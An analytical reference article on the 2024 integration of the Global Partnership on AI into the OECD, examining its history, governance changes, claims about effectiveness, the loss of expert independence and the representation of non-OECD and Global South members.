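# Reactions to and criticisms of the merger of the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD

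## How the Global Partnership on AI became part of the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments work with researchers, companies, trade unions and civil society groups on the responsible use of AI. It began in June 2020 with 15 members. In July 2024 its ministers announced that it would combine with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had housed GPAI's secretariat from the start. The combined body kept the GPAI name.

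The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich. It collects data, compares national policies and negotiates standards, few of which are legally binding. According to the *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (OECD, 2023), a Council leads the organisation's decision-making and oversees committees, each with one or more working parties on particular subjects. The Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, according to the terms of reference for the OECD's network of AI experts (OECD, 2024). GPAI has its own, separate council.

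In May 2019 the OECD adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first AI standard agreed between governments. It contains five principles for the responsible use of AI and five pieces of policy advice, together known as the OECD AI Principles. More than 40 countries had supported them by mid-2020, and the OECD updated the text in 2024. GPAI adopted the principles as its foundation, and a country that wants to join must commit to the values in them.

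### A climate panel for AI

The idea of a separate international body came from Canada and France. In June 2018, shortly before Canada hosted the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, the two governments called for an international study group on AI. Its members would be government experts and recognised figures from science, industry and civil society. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) stated that the group "must be able to work independently", with only a small permanent staff.

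By December 2018 the group had a name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and a proposed mandate. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would carry out analysis to guide AI policy and write reports and assessments at its members' request. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported that the panel was modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments helped establish a consensus on the climate crisis. Chivot, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, argued in December 2018 that the plan would harm international cooperation rather than help it.

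The United States was the only G7 country to stay out. The White House considered the panel unnecessary bureaucracy and thought its caution could slow AI development. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also objected that it seemed likely to duplicate work the OECD was already doing with its own AI experts and principles, a complaint that has new significance since the 2024 merger. France and Canada answered that the OECD would partly support the partnership and that the two programmes would complement each other.

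The United States reversed its position and joined GPAI in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, attributed the change to China. He said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, and that democracies needed shared principles of their own (Daily Excelsior, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the most detailed outside account of GPAI's history, gives a similar motive and adds that the United States also wanted to influence how the body developed.

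That essay dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, both a year too early. Italy hosted the 2017 summit at Taormina, Canada hosted the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, and France hosted the 2019 summit at Biarritz. *Previous G7 Summits*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, gives those years, though it misplaces Charlevoix in the United States. The Government of Canada also lists Charlevoix under 2018.

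The essay also wrongly attributes the change of name from "International Panel" to "Global Partnership" to American membership, saying that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The leaders at Biarritz were already using the new name on 26 August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), they "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI as a Canadian and French proposal and welcome the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. American objections may well have influenced the choice of name earlier, while Canada and France were still trying to persuade the United States to join. Neither slip affects what the essay says about the merger.

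GPAI started work on 15 June 2020. Its founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Their goal, set out in the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), was to close the gap between theory and practice on AI through research and applied projects. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

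The founders split support for this work between a secretariat at the OECD, which served the governing bodies, and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, which helped the experts with their projects. A third centre later opened in Tokyo. The centres relied on national funding. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) recorded a pledge of 10 million Canadian dollars over five years for the Montreal centre from Canada's federal government, with 5 million more from Quebec. The hosting plan that the OECD (2020) described on launch day also made it a permanent observer in GPAI's governing bodies and let its experts join the working groups.

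### From failed hosting talks to the New Delhi announcement

The OECD hosted the GPAI Secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. The main source on the negotiation that followed is the concept note of 26 June 2024, which set out the new partnership (GPAI, 2024). The Secretariat wrote the note at the members' request, and because it was based at the OECD, it had a stake in the result. The note gives dates and decisions but doesn't record who argued for what.

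During 2023 the members negotiated over a new memorandum. The Secretariat wrote that the talks "did not conclude successfully" but gave no reason. The members then backed a six-month extension of the old arrangement, to 30 June 2024, so that they could agree on a lasting model. At their New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". The declaration did not mention the hosting talks, but at the same summit the ministers welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group to consider GPAI's future structure.

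Eighteen members joined that group at first, out of the 29 that GPAI then had. It met five times between January and May 2024, and on 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council, the body through which member governments ran GPAI between the yearly meetings of ministers:

- GPAI would keep its existing governance structure, with a secretariat somewhere outside the OECD.
- GPAI and the OECD would create a new joint body under the GPAI name.

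The list did not include the arrangement GPAI already had, as a separate organisation with a secretariat at the OECD. The concept note does not explain why, though the failure of the 2023 talks is the likely reason. If so, the choice favoured the joint body, because members who wanted GPAI to stay separate would have had to find a new host, staff and money in less than four months, or obtain another extension. This is an inference from the dates, and no member is on record as having chosen the joint body for lack of time.

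The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day and asked the working group to work out the details. The Council set four priorities: keep GPAI's identity and brand, include a wide range of countries, make sure the operation served its members, and make it easy to work with experts and produce different kinds of output.

Members kept adjusting the text until the last week. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that it said more about the role of the three centres. One member, which the concept note does not name, then asked for further clarifications on budget oversight and on the equal standing of all members, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The Executive Council settled the final wording on 26 June and sent it to ministers for written approval by 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement was due to end. Ministers who did not reply would be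 counted as consenting.

At a special meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, ministers issued a declaration announcing "a renewed vision for GPAI through an integrated partnership with the OECD" (GPAI, 2024). The OECD (2024) said the two were "joining forces". The declaration and the concept note use the word "merger" only for the two organisations' expert groups. But it is a fair description of the whole outcome, because one secretariat replaced two, one set of governing bodies took charge of the shared programme, and the OECD's rules of procedure applied to all of it.

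The new Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December. To "remove any ongoing uncertainty" about its name, GPAI (2024) confirmed in the Belgrade declaration that it was officially called GPAI.

### How the combined body works

The Council is the meeting of members' ministers, normally held once a year. It sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions.

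The Plenary, which includes all member governments, does most of the governing and meets at least twice a year. It adopts the work programme and budget, admits new members and approves publications, all by consensus. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community attend as observers and can speak but not take part in decisions. For the rest of 2024, India, as GPAI's chair, ran the Plenary jointly with the Slovak Republic, which chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance.

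Between Plenary meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals but cannot make decisions itself. The concept note suggests that it meet about once a month. It includes the stakeholder groups, the three centres, the leaders of the expert working groups and some of the member governments.

The Secretariat consists of OECD staff. They organise the meetings and draft the reports, consulting the experts and taking comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary. A finished report appears under both the GPAI and OECD logos once the Plenary has approved it.

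The expert community combines GPAI's old Multistakeholder Experts Group with the OECD's own network of AI experts. Members nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of regions, disciplines and gender. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts the community's size at more than 500 specialists. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo also belong to it, and their own governments still fund them.

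### What is in dispute

Several disagreements follow from this history. One is over how badly GPAI was working before 2024 and whether joining the OECD was the right solution. Another is over who has influence. Canada and France had wanted experts who could work independently, and ministers had promised an independent identity only seven months before they announced the integrated partnership. It is debatable whether the experts' independence or GPAI's separate identity survives in a body that the OECD staffs and whose budget is part of the OECD's own. The position of members such as India, Brazil and Senegal, which have the same formal rights in GPAI as everyone else but no seat in the OECD, is also debatable.

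Very little published comment addresses the merger directly. One exception is the Brookings essay, which appeared in September 2024, before the new Plenary had met, and predicted that the combination would be much stronger than either part alone. Most of the other praise comes from the people who made the decision or carry it out, and governments seldom criticise their own projects in joint statements. When the Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, for instance, GPAI (2026) reported that ministers and heads of delegation had "underlined the success of the integrated partnership".

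Criticism of the merger is harder to find. At the Belgrade meeting, some delegations stressed the importance of a diverse membership and others wanted a stronger commitment to working with stakeholders, but nobody blamed the merger for anything, according to GPAI's (2025) summary. There are sharper objections to the OECD's role in AI governance generally. Critics of that role might also dislike the merger, but that is a guess unless they say so. Similarly, the partnership's rules leave trade unions out of the Plenary's decisions, but this is not evidence that any union has complained.

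## Whether GPAI was failing and whether the merger was the remedy

GPAI makes no binding rules, so its effectiveness depends on whether people use what it produces, whether its work influences policy, whether countries want to join, and whether it has enough steady funding to keep its staff. Its results before 2024 were mixed. Membership nearly doubled, but finances stayed weak, and there is little reliable evidence on how useful its work was.

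The argument that the merger would make GPAI more effective has three premises: that GPAI had produced too little of use, that its structure, funding and mandate were the causes, and that joining the OECD would remove those causes. Andrew Wyckoff's Brookings essay of September 2024 gives the fullest version.

Wyckoff led the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation from July 2009 to July 2023, according to the Brookings Institution's *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023). The OECD's profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*, confirms the post and the retirement date. He was in the post when the OECD adopted its AI Principles and during GPAI's first three years, so he was well placed to see what went wrong at GPAI, but he also had reason to think well of his former employer. Jerry Sheehan, who held the same post by July 2024, attended the New Delhi meeting at which ministers announced the merger, according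 to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), an Indian government release.

### Wyckoff's diagnosis

According to the Brookings essay, Canada and France welcomed the administrative convenience of the OECD but wanted an independent institution that they would lead. Their centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups, so in effect two countries organised all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of it, and outside bodies, even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

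The centres also made it hard to raise money. Governments can fund an international organisation fairly easily, but Wyckoff considers it "nearly impossible" for them to give money to another government's centre. Countries had joined GPAI expecting contributions to be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover and slowed GPAI's early progress. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

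Wyckoff thinks the unclear mandate did the most damage. Experts joined in the belief that they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that this was a job for governments, through bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for implementing policy. The experts became frustrated, and the result was what he calls "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD and its own expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents.

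### How much GPAI produced

Wyckoff does not count GPAI's outputs or say which he found useless. GPAI's experts gave a much more positive account in their *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), reporting that they had delivered 18 projects that year and planned 25 for 2024, 13 of which continued earlier work. The figure of 18 is uncertain, because the chair's opening letter also mentions 18 "solutions" still in the pipeline.

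One of these projects helped developers apply responsible AI principles as their products grew. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, reported that five teams completed a mentorship programme with GPAI experts. Each team identified its biggest obstacle and wrote a plan to address it, and the working group then published recommendations for governments and AI initiatives. This was the kind of practical work that governments had asked for, but five teams is few for a body with 29 members.

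The experts' chair, Inma Martinez, also claimed influence on policy. She wrote in the 2023 report that some of their work had found its way into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she named none, so the claim is hard to check. There is better evidence that the G7 took GPAI seriously. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) records that in October 2023 the G7 announced joint research on generative AI with GPAI and the OECD. The research was part of the Hiroshima Process, the G7's effort to agree on guidelines for advanced AI.

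Other parts of the experts' report support Wyckoff. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the United States asked for a quick analysis of generative AI. Martinez convened the centres and working group leaders in January 2023, but the resulting town hall did not take place until 15 May. She wrote that the experts could respond only because she had a direct relationship with one of the member governments. In September, 80 people from 18 countries came to a GPAI workshop in Montreal to plan new projects. The organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people were interested, although the members had made climate one of their four priorities. The workshop's first recommendation was for more contact between members and experts.

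Hardly any independent assessments exist that could settle the matter. Canada's industry ministry, ISED (2025), planned 25 programme evaluations for the five years to 2030, but neither GPAI nor the Montreal centre is on the schedule. This is probably because Canadian law requires an evaluation only for continuing grant programmes that spend an average of at least 5 million Canadian dollars a year, and the federal pledge to the Montreal centre came to 2 million a year. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* also does not list the centre among the strategy's main delivery bodies.

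In November 2024, the French parliamentary office that evaluates science and technology published a long report on AI by Sabatou and two colleagues. The report gave about half a page to GPAI's origins and structure. It called the OECD's principles and metrics the most accomplished technical thinking among some ten international projects on AI governance, and proposed putting global AI governance under a single organisation. The report did not judge GPAI's work, but it is striking that legislators in one of GPAI's two founding countries said so little about its results. This fits Wyckoff's complaint that GPAI lacked visibility.

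### Money, control and mandate

Wyckoff's case is strongest on funding, because the experts, who had no reason to help the OECD, described the same problem. They wrote in their 2023 report to GPAI that Canada and France provided the base funding for projects. The 12 new proposals for 2024 needed more money, so the experts invited other governments to adopt them.

The known sums were also small. The Canadian and Quebec pledges to the Montreal centre came to about 2.2 million US dollars a year at 2020 exchange rates. Even if France had given the Paris centre as much, the two centres together would have had less than Wyckoff's minimum, though this comparison leaves out the secretariat's budget.

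Wyckoff's point about control is partly right. Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, as CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) confirms, and Paris supported the other two. But the data governance group had co-chairs from the United Kingdom and Slovenia, and member governments approved the projects. Canada and France may have dominated because nobody else paid, in which case the other members' lack of ownership was partly their own choice.

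Wyckoff calls GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members its "most demonstrable success", but he also says that low expectations about contributions helped to attract those members. The growth and the shortage of money therefore had a common cause, and a country that joined when little was expected of it did not necessarily value the work very much.

The confusion over GPAI's mandate predated its launch. In May 2020, a month before GPAI opened, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly paper on global AI governance, found "little clarity" about GPAI's structure, mandate or relationship to other bodies. The documents supported both sides. The 2018 plan for an international panel referred to guiding AI policy, while the founders' statement of June 2020 referred to closing the gap between theory and practice. The experts continued to address policy after the launch. One of their earlier annual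 reports, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, has a section of recommendations for member governments.

### What the merger fixed

The merger most directly addressed the founders' control. All members now adopt the work programme and budget together in the Plenary, and the partnership includes the OECD's AI work. The merger also ended the uncertainty left by the failed hosting talks of 2023. Wyckoff expected the OECD's mix of regular dues and voluntary contributions to provide stability and flexibility. That expectation seems reasonable for the Secretariat.

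The centres' own governments still fund them, however, so the arrangement that Wyckoff blamed for much of the trouble has survived on a smaller scale. At least one centre, CEIMIA, has also found money elsewhere. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported its *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a report on making AI systems and rules work together across borders. The Brookings essay had warned that money from large technology companies comes with conditions, and joining the OECD did not remove the need for it, though there is no sign that Google.org's support affected the report's contents.

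The merger largely settled the dispute over GPAI's mandate in the governments' favour. They had argued that policymaking belonged in bodies like the OECD, and GPAI now operates inside one. Governments decide what it works on and approve what it publishes, while the experts advise, which is not the role that those who joined to make policy had expected. (Whether the experts can publish on their own is a separate question.) But Wyckoff points out that the OECD's working party on AI governance now works alongside the experts, which gives their work a direct route into policy recommendations and the OECD's non-binding standards. That could prove more useful than writing recommendations that governments had never agreed to consider.

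### Governments' verdicts

Several governments welcomed the merger as soon as ministers announced it. The Australian Government supported it and hoped to learn from both organisations' experts. The Slovenian Government's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* presented it as a way to expand the two organisations' collective reach. India chaired the ministers' meeting, and its Press Information Bureau said the consensus "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". None of the three said that GPAI had been failing. Their statements show that the merger had political support, including from India, a large country outside the OECD, but it was too early to assess the results.

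Ministers at the Council's meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 commended GPAI's accomplishments, called the integrated partnership a success and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, according to GPAI's summary of the meeting. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea co-chaired it. The Council had adopted declarations at its meetings in Tokyo, New Delhi and Belgrade between 2022 and 2024, but *GPAI Declarations*, the partnership's own list, has none for 2026. Neither the summary nor the list gives a reason. The summary's account of the praise carries less weight than a declaration would, because ministers adopt a declaration as their own text.

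It is also a self-assessment by the governments that run the partnership. The summary has no figures on budget, staff or the use of GPAI's work, and it names no policy that changed as a result. Its main specific claim is that GPAI had "built important bridges between research and AI policy development". The Slovenian Government had used almost the same words in July 2024, when the partnership had only just begun.

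The ministers' list of key projects is more informative. They presented it as a set of priorities for the future, but much of the work on it had begun before the merger:

- **Tracking public policy on AI.** This expands a service of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which opened in February 2020, four months before GPAI, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* noted. The plan for live data on computing capacity and investment is an addition.
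- **The catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.** Brookings describes a toolkit of this kind as OECD work that was already under way.
- **Reporting under the Hiroshima code of conduct.** Companies voluntarily report how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The G7 published the code in October 2023 and decided in June 2024, weeks before the merger, to prepare a tool for monitoring it, according to Sabatou and colleagues.
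- **AI in agriculture.** The closest precedent is GPAI's own. Its experts were already working in 2023 on the use of AI by small farming businesses, though nothing shows that the new project grew out of that one.
- **Agentic AI and the AI Policy Toolkit.** These have no obvious predecessor. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and the toolkit is meant to help countries, including non-members, plan their AI policies.

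Most of the 25 projects that the experts had planned for 2024 have no clear counterpart on this list. One of the proposals awaiting government funding was to audit how AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct, which would have been a tougher check than asking companies to report on themselves. In February 2026 the three centres reported to ministers separately from the OECD Secretariat, on pilots, challenges and activities for young people. They remain active, and in May 2026 CEIMIA publicised another workshop in Montreal (*Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026).

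Some of the listed work has since appeared, including the policy toolkit, which is online. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), which it catalogues under the GPAI name, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions about how they build, use and govern agentic AI. In late 2026 the OECD's AI site also carried *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, two analyses of what companies had reported under a second version of the Hiroshima framework.

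So the partnership is producing work on subjects that governments care about, as Wyckoff predicted. But he also thought the OECD was productive before GPAI joined it, and the OECD could probably have continued its policy database and tool catalogue without the merger. Crediting the merger with them would require evidence that it improved them or brought them to governments that had not used them before, and the ministers offered none.

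## Whether GPAI kept its multistakeholder character and independence

When GPAI's ministers announced its integration with the OECD in July 2024, they recalled their pledge of seven months earlier to strengthen its "independent and unique identity", but they did not quite renew it. In the paragraph that mentions independence, they "reaffirm" only their commitment to a diverse membership. They separately promised to retain and strengthen "GPAI's multistakeholder nature".

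These promises were about different things. In GPAI's 2023 declaration, ministers had called it a "key multilateral initiative", meaning one that governments run. The pledge of independence therefore probably meant keeping GPAI distinct from other international organisations. Ministers did not promise to make the experts independent of governments, although Canada and France had wanted something like that in 2018.

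Business, unions and civil society can take part in an international body by being heard, helping to set its agenda or sharing in its decisions. The body's independence can be organisational (it has its own staff, budget and rules), political (governments do not control it) or intellectual (its experts can publish without approval). The merger affected each of these differently, as shown by a comparison with the version of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* that ministers approved in Tokyo in November 2022.

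### Who decides, who sets the agenda and who is heard

Canada and France planned from the beginning for people outside government to help run the organisation. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft outline of the body that became GPAI, included a Steering Committee with representatives of states, industry, science and civil society. GPAI kept this idea, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the committee had five government members and six from outside government. The 2022 rules changed this to six of each, so non-government members had lost their majority well before the merger.

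The six expert seats went to the chair of the experts' group and to one representative each of science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. The experts elected their chair, who led the committee jointly with the chair of the Council. If anyone objected to a proposal, it needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes if all 12 members voted. The governments therefore could not pass a disputed proposal without the votes of at least two experts.

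The committee's powers were limited. It turned the experts' project proposals into an annual work plan, assigned experts to working groups and proposed which groups to open or close. The Executive Council, in which only governments voted, had to approve the plan and also appointed the experts. Ministers had the final say on themes.

Under the 2024 concept note, people from outside government no longer have a vote in any governing body. They previously shared in decisions about the draft work plan, but never had a vote on the final one. GPAI's description of itself has changed accordingly. In 2022 it described itself as "a multistakeholder initiative" of its members, experts and other participants. By February 2026 it described itself as a platform through which countries meet, "informed by a multi-stakeholder expert community" (GPAI 2026).

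Stakeholders can still influence the agenda, because everyone in the Steering Group may propose topics and projects. They had stronger protection under the old rules, which required the Steering Committee to consult a working group before changing projects the group had proposed. Even then, experts sometimes struggled to get their ideas adopted. Inma Martinez, their chair, wrote in the experts' 2023 report to GPAI that the Montreal workshop on new projects took place because the experts and the centres "fought hard for it". The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, had proposed the workshop in earlier years without success.

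The merger probably made it easier for stakeholders to be heard by governments. Previously, experts and outside organisations attended Council meetings only when governments invited them. Now business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and the three centres have standing places in the Plenary and at the ministers' meetings.

The kind of representation also changed. GPAI's experts served as individuals, not as representatives of any organisation or country. In 2023, 56% of the 150 experts came from science and 21% from industry, but only 8% from civil society and 2% (about three people) from trade unions. An official union delegation can speak for workers with more authority than three individuals could. However, the old rules reserved one of the 12 Steering Committee votes for labour.

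It is unclear whether trade unions and the technical community still have a place in the Steering Group. The concept note included both, but the OECD's current page about GPAI lists business, civil society and the centres among the group's members and mentions neither. The page is only a summary and may have omitted them for brevity. If they are no longer members, they have lost their regular opportunity to propose projects.

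The merger also changed how experts join. Under the old rules they could nominate themselves, and GPAI first admitted people this way in 2021, when it took 15. The OECD's own expert network took nominations from governments and from the four stakeholder groups, according to an OECD page on its membership. The concept note does not provide for self-nomination to the merged community. Governments already appointed all of GPAI's experts before 2024, but researchers could apply without a government sponsor.

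### Independence from the OECD and from governments

GPAI lost most of its organisational independence in the merger. Previously, the Executive Council agreed the Secretariat's budget three years at a time, and members were expected to fund it in equal shares. The Secretariat handled administration but had to stay out of "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Every GPAI publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

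The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the Secretariat. GPAI approves its own budget, but only as part of the overall budget that the OECD adopts. The OECD's financial regulations and data protection rules apply, and approved work carries both logos instead of a notice that the organisations were separate. GPAI still has its name, its own ministers' meeting and chair, and the right to settle some working methods by consensus. These are enough for the "unique" identity that ministers promised in 2023, but it is hard to call GPAI independent.

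GPAI and the OECD had been close from the start, though. Besides hosting GPAI's Secretariat, the OECD had a standing invitation to every expert working group, partly so that GPAI would not duplicate the OECD's work.

GPAI had much less political independence to lose. Governments approved projects, appointed experts, and could exclude an expert who acted against GPAI's values. A single member could stop a centre from accepting significant outside funding for a project.

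The merger changed how governments make decisions. Under the old rules, a two-thirds majority could override objections, which meant 20 votes if all 29 members took part. The Plenary, which now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, decides by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a decision. This gives governments more protection from one another, but it also means that one government's opposition can stop a project or report by the experts.

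The change in intellectual independence matters most to the experts. In the old GPAI, the experts leading a project approved its report, which was then the working group's "sole responsibility". Governments could comment on drafts but did not need to approve them. Today the Plenary must approve anything that carries the GPAI name and "declassify" it, the OECD's term for releasing a document to the public. Experts who want to work outside the official programme can use a separate "affiliated" label.

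### A hypothetical report

Suppose some GPAI experts want to publish a report concluding that a member government's system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flags poor applicants. The rules make it fairly clear what would happen.

Under the 2022 rules, the government's best chance to stop the report was to object when the Executive Council considered the work plan, but the other members could outvote it. Once the project had approval, the government could comment on the draft, but the experts could publish it anyway.

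To publish under the GPAI name today, the experts would first work with the Secretariat on an outline, which the Secretariat would take to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comments. The Secretariat would then write the full report in consultation with the experts and bring it back to the Plenary for approval. The government could press for changes at both Plenary stages and withhold its consent at the second.

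The government might not have to refuse consent openly, which could be embarrassing, especially if every other member supported the report. Secretariat staff would know that the report needed every member's consent, so they would have good reason to remove the country's name or turn the finding into general advice. This is a prediction from the rules, and no such case is on record.

The affiliated label lets experts bypass the Plenary. They would describe their plan to members through the Secretariat, and members would have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the label. The concept note gives no member a veto at this point, but it also has no procedure for handling objections. This route is freer than the old one in one respect, because experts would not have to send governments a draft of the report.

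Funding would be harder to find because the partnership's budget does not cover affiliated work. The experts would need support from one of the centres, a willing government or an outside funder, and a centre might hesitate to back a report that criticised its own government. The report would also carry a logo to distinguish it from work the Plenary had approved, so policymakers might take it less seriously.

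The merger made it much harder for the experts to criticise governments with GPAI's authority behind them. They remained free to do so under their own names.

### The centres and the larger expert community

The affiliated label is now in use as "GPAI Associated Project". According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo are supporting nine such projects under their 2026 work plan. One is the mentorship programme for developers, which began before the merger and called for a third group of teams in 2025. Another continues a student programme that GPAI's future of work group launched in 2021. New projects include datasets and models for a wider range of languages and cultures.

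The centres have kept some of the applied work that GPAI's founders wanted, but that work now has associated status and is outside the core programme. The page describes seven of the nine projects. None of the seven sets out to assess a member government's policies, so they don't show how members would react to a report like the hypothetical one.

Under the 2022 rules, the centres gave the experts administrative and operational support but had no seat on the Steering Committee. Each centre now has a seat on the Steering Group, which improves its formal position. In exchange, the Secretariat has taken over coordinating the expert community, which had been a large part of the centres' job.

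The merged expert community has more than 500 members, over three times as many as GPAI's had in 2023. (The page about the centres still gives "240+", but its count of member countries dates from the merger, so it is probably out of date.) Much of the increase must have come from adding the OECD's existing network. The larger group covers more subjects, but its size does not give experts more control over what GPAI publishes. It also includes government officials, many of whom run their own countries' AI strategies. Officials made up 6% of GPAI's experts in 2023, and the OECD has not given a comparable figure for the merged community.

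### The OECD's record with stakeholders

Wyckoff responds to worries about stakeholders by arguing that the OECD is unusually good at involving them. In the Brookings essay, he says it has had a formal mechanism for this since 2008, and that participants have "seats at the table", access to most documents and direct discussions with governments. He calls the merger of the two expert groups multistakeholderism "at its best". Business has had a channel since 1962, when the OECD's Council set up an official business committee, now called Business at OECD.

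There is some evidence that these channels work, as unions influenced the OECD AI Principles of 2019 without having a vote on them. The OECD's Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) took part in developing the Principles, which recognised unions as stakeholders and called for a "fair transition" for workers affected by AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, welcomed them that year as the first international AI standards developed in a multistakeholder setting.

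Civil society was less satisfied with the OECD's later guidance on how companies should identify and address harms from AI. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes how this network of civil society groups campaigned alongside unions for two years for the strongest possible text. The network was "disappointed" that the guidance did not identify the many risks to people and the environment, though it still considered it useful. The complaint did not concern the merger, but it shows that groups with good access to the OECD can still fail to persuade the governments that settle the text.

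### What stakeholders have said about the merger

No former GPAI expert appears to have criticised the merger in public, nor do the three centres or the OECD's business, trade union and civil society groups. The view of the OECD's technical advisory group is unclear.

Business had an opportunity to complain in February 2026, when its representative, Ulrik Knudsen, spoke at GPAI's Council in New Delhi. Business at OECD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation among stakeholders, proportionate regulation and investment in computing capacity. Business at OECD said it looked forward to continued dialogue with the OECD "as the global forum" for responsible AI frameworks. Knudsen was still the OECD's deputy secretary-general in November 2023, so he was unlikely to object to a larger role for the OECD.

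Unions have focused on other questions. In a discussion on AI with the business committee during the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, TUAC (2025) demanded a voice for workers in the governance of technology. That demand could apply to GPAI, but TUAC was not responding to the merger.

The centres' public statements are positive. *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), an OECD post about the Tokyo centre's workshop in May 2025, called the new GPAI "a big step forward" that combined the OECD's strength in policy with GPAI's practical experiments. A year later, when CEIMIA held its own workshop, it still described itself as a "neutral broker" and a key player in GPAI. Both centres depend on GPAI's member governments and benefit from their connection with the partnership, so they had little reason to criticise the merger publicly.

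Stakeholders' general silence is weak evidence that they are satisfied. The OECD's official groups already had access to its AI work and gained places in GPAI's governing bodies. The elected experts on the old Steering Committee lost the most formal power, but they were unpaid volunteers serving as individuals, with no organisation to object on their behalf.

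## Whether the Global South has a real voice in an OECD-led body

The merger moved a partnership that included India, Brazil and Senegal into an organisation to which none of them belongs. How much this matters depends on whether a voice means having a seat, having the same rights as other members, or helping to write the rules that countries must accept before joining. Developing countries hold about the same share of GPAI's seats as they did before the merger, and their rights as members are strong on paper, but they have much less say over the founding rules, which belong to the OECD.

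### Who has a seat

Just before the merger, GPAI's members were the European Union and 28 countries. Six of those countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger added the 16 OECD countries that had not joined GPAI. Thirteen are European, and the others are Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, and the OECD had recorded no other new members by September. The OECD still had 38 members early in the year, and Bulgaria hoped to become the next in 2027, according to BNR's *Bulgaria works to become the 39th member of OECD by 2027* (2026).

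| | Before the merger | July 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member countries | 28 | 44 | 46 |
| Outside the OECD | 6 (21%) | 6 (14%) | 8 (17%) |
| Global South | 5 (18%) | 8 (18%) | 8 (17%) |
| Africa | 1 (4%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| EU member states | 12 (43%) | 22 (50%) | 23 (50%) |

The Global South row starts with Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal and adds Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica at the merger. It leaves out Saudi Arabia, which is rich, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) includes it in the "Global Majority", the paper's term for a similar group. Counting Saudi Arabia would raise the latest share to 20%.

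The number of members outside the OECD shows how many have no seat in the organisation that hosts GPAI. It is a poor guide to how many are developing countries, because Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and Serbia and Malta are in Europe. The number of Global South members is a better guide, but four of the eight (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD and can defend their interests in its Council. The other four are Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal, and the merger brought in no other developing country without a Council seat.

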